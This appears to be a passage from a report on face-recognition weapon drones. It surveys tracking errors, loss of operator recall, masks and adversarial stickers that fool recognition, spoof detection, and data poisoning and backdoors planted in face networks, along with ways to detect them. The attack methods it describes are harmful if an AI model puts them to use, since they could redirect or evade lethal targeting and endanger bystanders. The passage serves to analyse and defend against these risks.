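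Researchers count how often the number assigned to a person or vehicle switches during a test. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Smooth-Motion Assumptions*, flew a small drone 80 to 120 metres up, turning and changing speed abruptly. On seven test videos, 11 trackers made between 256 and 6,452 switches each, an average of roughly 37 to 920 per video. *Tracking the Unstable* (2025) compares trackers on three other sets of drone footage. *WiDEVIEW* (2023) used an older tracker and did not film from a drone, but it covers only pedestrians and reports how many there were. Its results work out at about three switches per person.

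| Test footage | Source | What the trackers followed | Identity switches per tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynUAV, drone | Ye and colleagues | People and vehicles | 256 to 6,452 |
| VisDrone2019, drone | *Tracking the Unstable* | People and vehicles | 792 to 4,426 |
| VT-MOT-UAV, drone | *Tracking the Unstable* | People and vehicles | 412 to 1,421 |
| UAVDT, drone | *Tracking the Unstable* | Vehicles | 129 to 1,801 |
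| WiDEVIEW, not a drone | *WiDEVIEW* | 231 pedestrians | 729 |

These published counts combine dangerous switches with less dangerous ones, so they do not give the probability that a drone will attack the wrong man. A switch is dangerous when the tracker gives the target's number to someone else. The counts also include cases in which the tracker loses something behind a tree or a bridge and gives it a new number when it reappears, a problem that *Detector-Integrated Multi-Cue Association for Occlusion-Aware UAV Multi-Object Tracking* (2026) describes for vehicles. A drone following number 7 would then lose its target and might attack nobody.

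An army could also buy a poor tracker because it relied on the wrong score. The most common measure, multiple object tracking accuracy, combines missed detections, false detections and identity switches. *Globally Consistent Multi-People Tracking using Motion Patterns* (2016) explains that this measure penalises a switch only at the moment it happens, even if the tracker then follows the wrong person for minutes. In tests by Ye and colleagues, the tracker ByteTrack scored higher on it than BoostTrack (63% against 57%), despite making 3,136 switches to BoostTrack's 609. Another measure, IDF1, counts the whole mislabelled period and ranks BoostTrack higher.

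The risk grows with the time between recognition and strike. Suppose the wanted man passes close to someone three times a minute, and one pass in 50 transfers his number to the other person. The chance of at least one transfer within ten minutes is about 45%. Designers can reduce the danger by requiring a second face match just before the strike, but the drone would then miss many opportunities to strike because people look away.

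### A recall that does not arrive

Operators may discover a mistake after the drone has taken off, for example if an informant admits that he gave a false name or an analyst notices the cousin's photograph in the bomb-maker's file. Operators cannot call the drone back if jamming, hills or a damaged antenna has cut its radio link. The maker of the Kargu-2 says an operator can cancel an attack at any time before the strike, but this also requires a working link.

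Engineers can program a drone that loses contact with headquarters to fly home, circle until the link returns or carry on with the attack. Flying home is safest for bystanders, but it lets an enemy defeat the weapon with a jammer, so armies have a reason to let the drone carry on. A drone that does so relies on the copy of the target list it already has. If headquarters deletes a name at ten o'clock, a drone that lost contact at half past nine will still search for that man. A time limit stored on the drone would contain the problem by barring it from attacking after a set period until it regains contact.

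Even with a working link, an operator may not have time to intervene. A drone that dives from 300 metres away at 30 metres a second leaves its operator ten seconds to notice the error and send the order. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, the Ukrainian AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn questioned whether someone supervising several AI-enabled systems could intervene fast enough (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

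### The right man, but not a lawful target

Even when the list is accurate and every part of the system works, a match shows only who someone is. The law of war forbids attacks on civilians who are not taking part in the fighting. It also protects fighters who are *hors de combat*, meaning they have surrendered, been captured or been disabled by wounds. Andersin notes in her Lieber Institute article that face recognition cannot determine whether a person belongs to either group.

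This is because the network is trained to ignore most of what changes about a man from one moment to the next. The wanted man's face may score 0.89 whether he walks out of a house with his hands up or carrying a rifle. A drone could run a separate classifier to detect raised hands or a body on the ground, but that software makes its own mistakes. A man lying still may be wounded, asleep, or aiming a weapon.

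A person's status can also change much faster than a target list is updated. A commander may approve an attack on a fighter in the morning, and a shell may have knocked the fighter unconscious by noon. The face match is still correct, but the facts that justified the attack have changed, so someone has to check the fighter's condition as close to the strike as possible. That check may not protect a man wrongly listed as a fighter.

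## Disguises, masks and computed patterns that deceive the camera

People can also mislead a weapon by changing what its camera records. A wanted man can cover his face, or his allies can put up a photograph of him somewhere else. Engineers call it a presentation attack when someone shows the camera a disguise, mask, photograph or other artefact to hide or fake an identity. An adversarial pattern is instead a design, for a sticker or glasses frames for example, that a computer calculates to change the face template a recognition network produces.

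A good silicone mask can fool both people and software because it looks like a different face. An adversarial pattern exploits the way the network computes templates. People can still easily recognise a man who has a sticker with such a pattern on his forehead, but the network may give him a template quite unlike his usual one. The evidence on both methods comes from laboratory experiments and from tests of access-control and surveillance systems, none of which involved a weapon.

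### Hiding a face or faking one

Covering the face takes no technical skill, and a scarf does not attract attention in dust, cold or strong sun. Make-up and prosthetics, such as an artificial nose or chin, take more work but leave a face visible to people nearby. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) tested face paint designed to defeat recognition, with funding from the Luxembourg Army. They acknowledge that covering the face would give simpler and stronger anonymity in most situations.

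An impostor can pose as a wanted man by holding up a photograph or phone showing his face, or by wearing a printed or silicone mask of it. The matcher may be working perfectly when it accepts the photograph, since the image does show the wanted man. A stricter threshold gives little protection, because a sharp photograph can score as high as the man himself. The system needs a separate check that a living face is in front of the camera.

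### How software detects a fake face

Presentation attack detection looks for physical differences between a real face and an imitation. Paper differs from skin in colour and texture, and a photograph lacks the depth of a face. A screen can produce a rippled interference pattern on camera. Some software measures the tiny colour changes that the pulse causes in skin. A phone can also prompt its user to blink or turn their head.

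A detector can accept a fake or reject a living person. Developers can reduce one error by moving a threshold, but this increases the other, as in face matching. Testers call the share of fakes accepted the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER), and the share of living people rejected the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER). Neither rate is informative alone, since software that rejects every face has an APCER of zero.

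*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) tested detectors that use only software and ordinary pictures. Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* reports that the test covered 82 detectors, that the best caught most fakes in the laboratory, and that combining several improved the results. Realistic silicone masks seem to have been harder to detect. Biometric Update's *Alice gets high scores for PAD face biometric ID verification*, which relays a supplier's announcement, reports that only three algorithms rejected fewer than 5% of real people in that part of the test.

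Extra sensors can do much better. In 2017 ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, announced Odin, a research programme on detecting fake faces, fingerprints and irises. The research agency IARPA ran the programme and also funded the BRIAR tests of long-range recognition. One of Odin's concerns, that a disguise can stop the government from finding a person it is looking for, applies equally to a drone. IARPA's *Odin* (2021) sets a target of detecting 97% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 0.2%, and reports that the new methods met or exceeded the programme's goals.

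One of the teams, at the University of Southern California, lit people with LEDs of several wavelengths, some infrared, and recorded them with synchronised cameras. A mask may have the right colour but reflect infrared light differently from skin, or block the warmth of the face. Bhagi reports in *Sensors and Sensibility*, an article from the university, that the face system made no errors in a three-week outside test with about 700 participants.

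*Substantial improvements to biometric spoof attack detection possible in short term*, a Biometric Update article, reports that the tests in November 2019 involved 699 people, 977 fake faces, fingers and eyes, and 244,789 trials. The article summarises a talk by Stergios Papadakis of Johns Hopkins University, who helped run the tests. Make-up artists had trained to challenge the software. But every attack came from public sources, such as journals, hacker sites and YouTube, so the results are weaker evidence about disguises that an intelligence service develops in secret. Another part of the programme, Loki, tried out the detectors under a classified announcement, because IARPA expected that weaknesses in government systems might be secret.

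### Why these checks may fail at a distance

Odin's best results came from people who presented themselves to a machine. A drone cannot use a test that requires the person to blink. It could carry infrared lamps, but unless it focuses the beam, a lamp delivers only about a ten-thousandth as much light to a face 100 metres away as to one 1 metre away. Distance also removes the fine texture that distinguishes skin from paper or silicone, along with the detail that distinguishes one person from another.

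Fang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Surveillance Face Anti-spoofing*, tested detection under more difficult conditions. They used ordinary surveillance cameras to film 101 people in 40 places, including cinemas, car parks and security lanes. The people moved about naturally, in daylight and at night, sometimes in snow. Some wore masks, and the researchers also filmed posters, life-size cardboard figures and a television showing faces. The table gives the results of the researchers' own detector, which had the lowest average error in each of these tests.

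| Test on surveillance footage | Fakes accepted | Real faces rejected |
|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar kinds of fake | 11% | 10% |
| Poor images only | 19% | 13% |
| Head-shaped masks that were not in the training data | 41% | 12% |

Detectors trained on close-range footage did far worse. When Fang and colleagues tested four of them on the surveillance videos, the average of the two error rates was between 40% and 46%, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer detectors may do better, but "long distance" in this research means more than 3 metres, and a drone may be thirty times as far away.

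Even reliable mask detection is less useful in a weapons system than at a bank. A bank can solve its problem by refusing a customer who wears a mask, but an army that detects a mask still does not know who is wearing it. Detection can therefore help an army reject a decoy, but not identify someone in disguise.

A spoof alarm is weak evidence of guilt, so it is safer to let it cancel an attack but never justify one. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 people on the army's road wear masks. A detector that met Odin's target would give about 10 correct alarms and 20 false ones. With the error rates in the first row of the table, it would give 9 correct alarms and about 1,030 false ones. Papadakis warned that people wearing ordinary make-up, with no intention to deceive, could also confuse a system. Letting alarms cancel attacks would allow a masked fighter to escape, but the mask would probably have hidden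 him from the matcher anyway.

### How a pattern changes a face template

Let f(x) be the template that a network computes from a picture x, and let x + p be a picture of the same face with the pattern p on it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, distinguish two goals. In evasion, which they call dodging, the attacker looks for a pattern that makes his face score low against a normal picture of himself:

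make similarity(f(x + p), f(x)) as low as possible

In impersonation, he has a picture y of a chosen person and looks for a pattern that makes his own face score high against it:

make similarity(f(x + p), f(y)) as high as possible

Evasion is easier than impersonation because it can succeed by moving the template in almost any direction, while impersonation has to move it toward a particular person's template. In the earlier three-number example, the wanted man's template is (1, 2, 2) and the threshold is 0.5. If a pattern changes his template to (2, 2, −1), his score falls to 0.44 and the drone fails to recognize him. Many other changes would also work, such as one to (2, −2, 1), which scores 0. But a man whose own template is (2, −2, 1) can impersonate him only if the pattern moves it close to (1, 2, 2), for example to (2, 1, 2), which scores 0.89.

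A pattern that deceives facial recognition in a digital image, where the attacker controls every pixel, often fails on a real face. Printers and cameras alter a sticker's colours, and the sticker bends around the forehead and never sits exactly in the calculated position. The wearer also smiles, turns and walks from sunlight into shade. Researchers therefore look for a pattern that works on average over many simulated angles, expressions and lighting conditions. Such a pattern is more robust, but it is usually less effective for any single view than one designed for that view.

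Borsukiewicz and colleagues used an image generator to add striped and chevron patterns to photographs of faces. With the most effective pattern, ten recognition models recognised the faces only 26% of the time on average. When the researchers painted the same pattern on 20 real people, the models recognised them 80% of the time. A disguise can therefore be much less effective in practice than in a computer simulation.

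Distance probably weakens patterns further, because a sticker's details are lost when the face is only a few pixels wide in the image. A camera with a zoom lens could capture the pattern if turbulence and motion did not blur it.

### Why patterns sometimes work on unknown software

An enemy will rarely have a copy of the network inside a weapon, but he can compute a pattern against a public network and hope that it transfers, or also works on the unknown one. Patterns can transfer because good networks learn to arrange faces in similar ways. *Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026) builds on the finding that two people who get a high or low similarity score from one well-trained network tend to get a similar score from another. A pattern that moves a face away from its usual place in one network may therefore do the same in the other.

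Facial recognition models are only roughly alike, so a pattern computed against one model tends to work less well on others, especially for impersonation. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition*, Zheng, Fan and colleagues (2021) computed stickers against ArcFace, a widely used recognition network. The stickers raised the wearers' average similarity to a chosen person by 0.21 on ArcFace, but by only 0.08 to 0.12 on three other networks.

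### What patterns have achieved on real faces

In the best-known experiment, from 2016, Mahmood Sharif and colleagues printed patterns on the frames of glasses and showed that software could mistake the wearer for someone else. The experiment is now mostly of historical interest. As Zheng and colleagues explain, its models could distinguish at most 143 people, and later researchers found that the glasses did not fool ArcFace.

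Zheng and colleagues pasted a sticker on the forehead of each of ten people, who sat 50 centimetres from the camera. The wearers' average similarity to their own photographs fell from 0.92 to 0.31. When each person tried to impersonate one of the others, the average similarity to that person rose from 0.09 to 0.30. The researchers reported scores instead of success rates because a success rate depends on the match threshold. They concluded that attacking face recognition in the physical world was "intrinsically hard" and that results to date were far from satisfactory.

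Evasion has since improved. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a single printed patch that works on many people. Ten volunteers wore it on their foreheads while walking towards a camera, at distances the researchers did not report. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of video frames. FaceNet, an older network that the researchers had not used to design the patch, misidentified them in 92% to 99%.

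FaceNet's failure is weaker evidence of the attack's strength than it appears. In the same researchers' simulations, pasting a stranger's forehead onto the face defeated FaceNet in 68% of cases but ArcFace in only 6%. The video test also appears to count a failure whenever a stranger in the database scores higher than the wearer, although the wearer could still score above a weapon's match threshold.

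Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, attacked a commercial camera whose software they did not know. Five volunteers each held a phone near their mouth, displaying a pattern computed for that person to fool three public neural networks. The camera failed to identify the right person in 48% or 56% of trials, depending on the version of the method, compared with 24% to 28% for earlier patterns. A blank screen or a random pattern did not have this effect, so the failures were not simply due to the phone covering part of the face. The paper does not say how far the volunteers stood from the camera. The experiment shows that keeping a model secret does not fully protect it.

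The face paint that Borsukiewicz and colleagues tested worked better on some models than on others. With the most effective pattern, two versions of FaceNet recognised the wearers only about half the time, but five of the ten models still recognised them more than 90% of the time. Those five included all three that use transformers, a newer network design. The computed pattern lowered the average recognition rate from 99.5% to 80.2%, while random paint of the same kind lowered it to 94.9%.

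Conditions in that experiment favoured the software. The researchers took each person's photographs on the same day, in good, steady light, and set the thresholds to suit those photographs. The paint lowered most scores but did not always push them below the threshold, so it might work better against a drone that has only an old photograph and a blurred view. Several volunteers reported that their phones would not unlock while they wore the paint.

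*Ghost Attack* (Fitzsimmons and Czajka, 2026), the strongest recent physical test of impersonation, used an old stage illusion in which a pane of glass between the camera and a face reflected a second face over the first. The camera was within 36 inches (91 centimetres). The test covered 100 identities and five models, with the threshold set to a false match rate of 1%. The models identified the face as the reflected person in 0% to 7% of frames. These averages include frames with a weak reflection or none, so the success rate may have been higher with the strongest reflection.

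That experiment used pictures on screens for both faces, so it does not show how well the illusion works on a living person. The threshold was also far looser than that of a phone's face lock.

| Experiment | Disguise | Camera distance | Model | Evasion | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Forehead sticker | 50 cm | ArcFace | Similarity to self fell from 0.92 to 0.31 | Similarity to target rose from 0.09 to 0.30 |
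| Kaznacheev and colleagues | Forehead patch | Not stated | ArcFace | 63% to 72% of frames | Not tested |
| Kaznacheev and colleagues | Forehead patch | Not stated | FaceNet | 92% to 99% of frames | Not tested |
| Leonenkova and colleagues | Phone screen near the mouth | Not stated | Unknown, in a commercial camera | 48% to 56% of trials | Not tested |
| Borsukiewicz and colleagues | Face paint | Two distances, not stated | Ten models | 20% on average, from 3% to 51% | Not tested |
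| Fitzsimmons and Czajka | Reflected face | Up to 91 cm | Five models | Original face not accepted in 43% to 74% of frames | 0% to 7% of frames |

The camera stayed within a metre in the two experiments with a stated distance, and none of the experiments includes results from the air. Zheng and colleagues moved their camera by no more than 5 degrees sideways and 2 degrees up or down, while a drone may look down at 45 degrees. The choice of models is also a limitation. Wang and colleagues reviewed 40 papers published between 2016 and 2024 and note that security research lags behind, with most attacks tested on classic networks.

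### Could an enemy redirect a weapon this way?

Evasion alone can endanger bystanders if operators respond by lowering the threshold. Suppose a fighter wears a sticker that lowers his average score to 0.31, as in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues. To catch him about half the time, the operators would have to lower a threshold of 0.4 to about 0.3. In the earlier invented bell-curve example, this change raises the chance of at least one false match among 200 bystanders from 0.6% to about 24%.

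To redirect the weapon, an enemy has to make it identify someone or something else as the target. The simplest decoy is a photograph. If the drone's software does not check whether a face belongs to a living person, a poster of the wanted man could draw an attack on the building where it hangs. The poster is an easier target than the man because it keeps still and always faces the same way. A face printed a metre wide also spans as many pixels in the camera's image as a real face less than a sixth as far away.

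People can also deceive the camera unintentionally. A supporter may wear a shirt with his leader's portrait, or a crowd at a rally may wear paper masks of the leader, without knowing that a drone is searching for that face. This is the most plausible way for a bystander to resemble a target unknowingly, and it requires no computed pattern.

None of these experiments measured how often a drone would attack a picture, and a drone has ways to avoid that mistake. As it flies past a real head, the nose begins to hide one cheek, while a flat picture only gets narrower. If the drone measures the distance to a face, it can work out the face's size and reject one that is a metre wide. A heat camera can show that nobody is standing where the poster hangs. It would not expose the man in the printed shirt, because his body is warm, so the software would also have to check that the face is at the top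 of a body.

A person in a realistic mask would be harder to detect. Fang and colleagues found that their detector accepted 41% of unfamiliar head-shaped masks as real faces on surveillance cameras. They did not test whether a face matcher would identify the wearers as the people depicted, so 41% is not a decoy's success rate. The result suggests that the method could work at a few metres, but whether it would deceive a drone's camera is unknown. An enemy could force a prisoner to wear the mask or lie to the wearer about its purpose.

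Adversarial patterns are a poor way to make an unsuspecting bystander resemble the target. The researchers computed the impersonation stickers for particular pairs of people, using video of the wearer. Only three of the ten pairs had an average similarity above 0.35, the threshold in the city surveillance system described earlier, though thresholds differ between models. An enemy would need good pictures of the bystander, an excuse to put the pattern on his face, and a pattern that works from much further away than 50 centimetres. The reflected face is even less practical, because someone would have to hold the glass in the drone's line of sight.

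A low success rate per frame would still be dangerous if a weapon attacked at the first match. In the experiment by Fitzsimmons and Czajka, one of the better models misidentified the face as the reflected person in 7% of frames, but did so at least once in 27 of the 100 videos, each only 12 to 15 seconds long.

### Defences and the attacks that beat them

A higher threshold makes impersonation harder but evasion easier, because the wearer's score does not have to fall as far to avoid a match. Even a high threshold may not stop a sophisticated impersonator. Kim and colleagues attacked Amazon's Rekognition at a threshold of 99, which Amazon recommends for law enforcement. Using the scores the service returned for only 100 test images per person, they produced face images that matched the enrolled person 92.8% of the time. On public models with a false match rate of one in a million, the attack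 succeeded 33% to 89% of the time.

This attack took place entirely in a computer. To use its result against a drone, the enemy would have to show the image to the camera or feed it directly into the recognition software. He would also lack access to the scores of a drone in flight, though he might be able to obtain them from a captured one. An enemy who already has a photograph of the wanted man, as the man's comrades usually do, does not need this method. The attack is relevant to weapons mainly because a threshold that makes chance matches rare does not make deliberate ones equally rare.

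Better networks offer more protection. ArcFace resisted the 2016 glasses, and several newer models mostly resisted the face paint. But researchers then designed stickers that worked on ArcFace, so if a weapon keeps the same model for decades, enemies have time to find a pattern that defeats it. An update may make an old pattern useless, but the army would also need to test the new network for new weaknesses.

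Some models that resist attacks also miss more genuine matches, which may be a good trade-off for a weapon. In tests by Fitzsimmons and Czajka at a false match rate of 1%, MagFace, a network that takes image quality into account, never identified a face as the reflected person. But even without an attack, it failed to recognise 15% of the faces, while three of the other four models recognised all of them.

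Requiring several networks to agree should also help. In the system that Pangelinan and colleagues proposed for poor images, a decoy would have to fool all ten networks. Patterns that transfer from one network to another weaken this defence, and attackers already compute them against several networks at once, as Leonenkova and colleagues did. The networks should therefore differ in design and training data, because similar networks may share the same weakness. Requiring a match in most frames would probably have blocked many of the brief matches in the reflected-face videos. Neither rule stops a clear photograph of the target, which should match on every network and in every frame.

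Attackers have also defeated spoof detectors, which are meant to reject fake faces. Borsukiewicz and colleagues cite earlier work in which people wore 3D-printed patterns that got past both recognition software and spoof detectors. Fitzsimmons and Czajka report that three detectors accepted between 80% and 96% of frames with a strong reflection as living faces. But the detectors also accepted 90% to 95% of the frames without any reflection. Those frames showed a face on a laptop screen, which a working detector should have rejected, so the experiment is better evidence that these detectors are weak than that the illusion is effective.

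Attackers can interfere with the camera as well as the face. *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026) describes disrupting a phone camera's picture with a wire loop around the phone, but an attacker could hardly do this to a drone in flight. Attackers who can tamper with the training data have a stronger option. They can plant a backdoor that makes the network respond to an object they choose, such as a particular pair of glasses.

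The most promising defence for a weapon is to combine several kinds of evidence that one disguise cannot easily fake. A drone could require a facial match from two angles, a depth measurement that fits a real head and a heat image that fits a living person. Each check adds weight and cost, and makes the drone more likely to abort an attack. An army that wants cheap drones that seldom miss their target therefore has an incentive to leave the checks out.

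## Tampering with training data and models

An enemy can also tamper with a recognition network before an army installs it in a weapon. One method is data poisoning, the corruption of the photographs or labels the network learns from. Poisoning may make the network less accurate for everyone. It can also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the image contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as a particular cap. Researchers have planted backdoors in many face recognition networks in the laboratory, but their papers do not report one in a fielded weapon.

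An army should notice a general loss of accuracy in its acceptance tests. If an attacker puts wrong names on a quarter of the training photographs, for instance, the network learns to treat some strangers as one person and makes more errors on ordinary faces. In this kind of attack, the attacker also cannot choose whom the weapon will hit. A backdoor, by contrast, leaves the test results almost unchanged. Biometric Update's *It's like The Manchurian Candidate but with brainwashed AIs* reports the US Army's version of this distinction, in which poisoning generally aims to disrupt a model completely, while a trojan (another word for a backdoor) avoids obvious failures and causes harmful decisions.

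### Where tampering can happen

Developers often train networks on photographs from the web, so an attacker can publish altered pictures and wait for someone to download them. This requires no break-in, but the attacker usually controls neither the labels nor the rest of the data. *Wicked Oddities* studies an attacker who knows nothing about the model and supplies pictures of only one category, which in face recognition means one person. Choosing carefully which of those pictures to alter made the attacker's backdoor more effective.

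An attacker has more power if he supplies a finished network. Training a good one takes a lot of computing, so many developers download or buy one and adapt it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, concludes that no single organisation can practically vet all the outside data and models it uses.

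A contractor who fine-tunes a network for an army can choose the pictures and labels and change the training process. An insider may have similar access. *Resurrecting Trust in Facial Recognition* (2022) counts people who know an organisation's security systems well as possible attackers. Such an insider could replace the approved network with an altered copy after the acceptance tests. An army can detect this by recording the approved file's cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it. The hash does not help if the network was already compromised when the army tested it.

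Drones of the same type will probably carry the same network, so one compromised file could affect all of them. Similarly, EFF, a US digital rights group, wrote in a 2018 white paper that whoever can seize control of one drone by hacking it may be able to seize them all.

### How a backdoor works

The U.S. Army's *Software detects backdoor attacks on facial recognition* (2020) gives the example of a black-and-white cap. The attacker plants photographs of people wearing the cap in the training data, all labelled as one man, Frank Smith. The network has to learn similar templates for all these photographs, and because the faces differ, the easiest way is to rely on the cap. The rest of the training data still trains it to tell ordinary faces apart.

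In the earlier three-number example, the wanted man's template is (1, 2, 2), and a bystander with the template (2, −2, 1) scores 0 against him. Suppose the cap changes their templates to (−2, 1, 2) and (−2, 2, 1), which score 0.89 against each other, above the threshold of 0.5. But the wanted man in his cap scores only 0.44 against a photograph of himself without it, so the drone would miss him. A false match requires the cap to appear both in the photograph on the target list and on the bystander. If it appears in only one of these places, the likely result is a miss.

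Acceptance tests on ordinary photographs will not reveal the backdoor, however many the army uses, if nobody in them wears the cap.

Early experiments attacked networks that sort pictures into a fixed set of known people, but a weapon's network has to compare people who were not in its training data. Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025) found in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems* that the older attacks worked poorly on such networks. They made a backdoor work by changing the formula that guides the training, which an attacker who only publishes photographs cannot do.

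### Tests on complete recognition systems

Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) showed in *SoK* that altering the data can be enough to plant a backdoor. They tested 20 combinations of face detector, spoof detector and recognition network, with a backdoor in one part at a time. They measured how often two different people with the same trigger passed every step and were matched to each other. The table gives results for one combination. The researchers added these triggers to the pictures digitally. The "wave" is a striped pattern over the whole face.

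| Part with the backdoor | Training images altered | Trigger | Performance without the trigger, before and after | Success against that part alone | Success against the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face detector | 10% | Small blue square | Precision 97.8%, then 98.6% | 99.3% | 29.4% |
| Face detector | 5% | Wave | Precision 97.8%, then 97.9% | 92.4% | 93.4% |
| Spoof detector | 10% | Glasses | Error rate 2.8%, then 2.2% | 100% | 52.5% |
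| Spoof detector | 10% | Wave | Error rate 2.8%, then 2.2% | 100% | 82.5% |
| Recognition network | 5% | Small patch | Accuracy 99.6%, then 99.5% | About 100% | 19.8% |
| Recognition network | 5% | Wave | Accuracy 99.6%, then 99.6% | About 100% | 71.3% |

The last column shows the product of the success rates of the separate steps. With the small patch, the detector found 99% of the faces, the spoof detector accepted 20.5% of those as living, and the recognition network matched 97.8% of the remaining pairs, which gives an overall rate of 19.8%. The spoof detector therefore stopped most of these attacks, although it was not designed to look for backdoors. On a drone without a spoof detector, the other two rates would give a success rate of about 97%.

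A backdoor in the face detector can cause false matches even when the recognition network is clean, so an army that inspects only the recognition network would miss it. In these experiments, the trigger made the detector misplace the eyes, nose and mouth as if the head had tilted by 30 degrees. The alignment step then produced a crooked face, unlike any in the recognition network's training data, and the network produced similar templates for many of these faces. *Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Face Detection* (2025), by the same team, first demonstrated this attack.

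An attacker who poisons a spoof detector's training data can make it accept chosen fake faces. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) describes a way to hide features of a fake face in training pictures of living people without visibly changing the pictures, so inspecting them by eye would not reveal the tampering.

The backdoors had a small and inconsistent effect on normal accuracy. At a false match rate of one in 10,000, a backdoor raised one recognition network's miss rate from 15.3% to 20.1%, but lowered another's from 30.7% to 26.3%. A buyer without a clean copy for comparison cannot tell from such figures whether anyone has tampered with the network.

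The attack on the recognition network also worked with much less altered data. When Le Roux and colleagues altered only one training picture in 2,000, the trigger still matched at least 99.5% of pairs. At one in 10,000, it matched no more than 4.2%. In a training set of five million pictures, those rates equal 2,500 and 500 altered pictures. A network learns from small batches of pictures, and the researchers think that when most batches contain no trigger, the network forgets the trigger before it appears again.

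These results are for an attacker who can also change the labels. When Le Roux and colleagues altered pictures of one person and left the labels correct, the recognition network matched only about 4% of the pairs that reached it with the small patch, but still matched 97.5% with a larger, mask-like pattern. An attacker who can only publish pictures may therefore need a more conspicuous trigger.

Physical triggers were less reliable. One network was trained to respond to a beige sticky note and tested on photographs of ten people holding one. About 70% of photo pairs matched when both were taken on the same day, but only about 20% matched when they were taken on different days, probably because the lighting had changed. Covering two sides of the note or drawing a large circle on it also stopped the trigger from working. The 20% figure is more relevant to a weapon because a photograph on a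 target list may be months old. A drone's camera would also be much further from the note than the webcam used in this test.

### A backdoor without a trigger

Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023), in *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, built a backdoor that makes a network confuse two people chosen by the attacker, without either of them wearing anything special. They edited the weights in the last layer of FaceNet to remove the features that distinguish those two people. The edited network classified pictures of the actors Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson as the same person 98.47% of the time. Its accuracy on other people fell by less than 0.05% in most experiments.

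The attacker needs a copy of the network and some photographs of the two people. He does not need the training data, the target list or any further training, and he can present the edited network as an ordinary fine-tuned version. An acceptance test would reveal the edit only if it compared those two people.

The same method can hide someone. Zehavi and colleagues edited the network so that it failed to match two pictures of a chosen celebrity 97% to 98% of the time. Hiding ten celebrities in one network reduced the success rate for each by no more than about one percentage point. An enemy could use this to protect its commanders without disguising them.

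The experiments do not show how well the edit works on newer networks or on blurred pictures from a drone.

### How to look for a backdoor

One approach is to reconstruct the trigger. In 2019 a US Army-funded team at Duke University won a competition with software that did this. The software had to identify the person the attacker had chosen as the false identity, as well as the trigger's position and appearance in the picture. It scanned all 1,284 people the network could recognise, flagged those with unusually strong responses, and then recovered the trigger's likely shape and colour. Two connected ovals in front of the eyes, for example, would suggest sunglasses. A nine-month grant of up to $60,000 paid for the work.

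This scan is harder to run on a weapon's network. Developers train a network to name the people in the training data, then remove the part that produces the names and keep the part that computes templates. A buyer who receives only the remaining part has no list of identities to scan.

Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, searched for triggers that a person could wear, such as hats and false moustaches. Their method's top five guesses included the right kind and colour of object for 74% of the backdoors. The figure fell to 20% for triggers that combined two objects. At one setting, the method detected 94% of compromised networks but also flagged half of the clean ones. The networks in this study also recognised only a fixed set of people.

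Some of those false alarms may have pointed to real weaknesses. Reese and colleagues found that networks can develop "natural trojans" when they learn a misleading shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. If most photographs of one person in the training data show the same helmet, a network might learn to rely on the helmet. It could then match two different men wearing that helmet, even though nobody had tampered with the network or its training data.

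TrojAI also tested methods that look for statistical oddities in a network's internal numbers. These are fast and work best on small networks when the inspector has clean networks for comparison, but are much less effective on large ones. Trigger reconstruction needs more computing power and was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions. Neither method transferred easily from one kind of AI to another, so a good result on object recognition does not show that a method will work on face templates.

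Trigger reconstruction cannot find a backdoor that has no trigger. Zehavi and colleagues found a mathematical trace of their edit that an inspector could look for, but they then designed a version without it.

Requiring several networks to agree, as in the defence against disguises, may be more promising. Le Roux and colleagues describe such a defence, but they had not tested it against their own attacks, and they note that at least one network must be free of tampering. Requiring agreement would also help against the edit that merges two people. A second network from an unrelated supplier should give Freeman and Johansson a low similarity score, and the disagreement could cancel the weapon's attack. But two suppliers may have adapted the same public network, so an army would have to check where both networks came from.

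A developer who controls the training can do more to prevent backdoors. Le Roux and colleagues noticed that networks learn a false identity built on a trigger faster than they learn real people, so they removed the ten identities, out of thousands, that the network learned fastest. This stopped the backdoor in all five network designs they tested, and accuracy stayed about the same. They also recommend limiting the number of pictures of each person. These measures take little effort, but an army that buys a finished network has to trust that the supplier took them.

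Records of where each image and network came from can narrow the search for tampering, but they do not rule it out at a trusted source. Some systems check incoming images for triggers. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) proposes this partly because repairing a large face recognition network takes a lot of computing. It warns that some triggers, such as light make-up, look natural enough to be hard to detect.

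An army that finds a backdoor may not be able to remove it. In 2020 a member of the Duke team expected that a backdoor with a known trigger would be simple to remove by retraining the network to ignore the trigger. After several more years of research, Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, because some of the hidden behaviour may survive. For a weapon, it would be safer to discard the network and train a new one on data the army can trace.

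### What an enemy would need to redirect a weapon

Daigle (2020), in *Facial-recognition technologies can carry cybersecurity, AI vulnerabilities*, described a US Army project to recognise faces with heat cameras and warned that tampering could make such software misidentify an untargeted person or let a target escape. Here too, an escape is easier to arrange, because the target can wear the trigger and the target list can contain an ordinary photograph of them.

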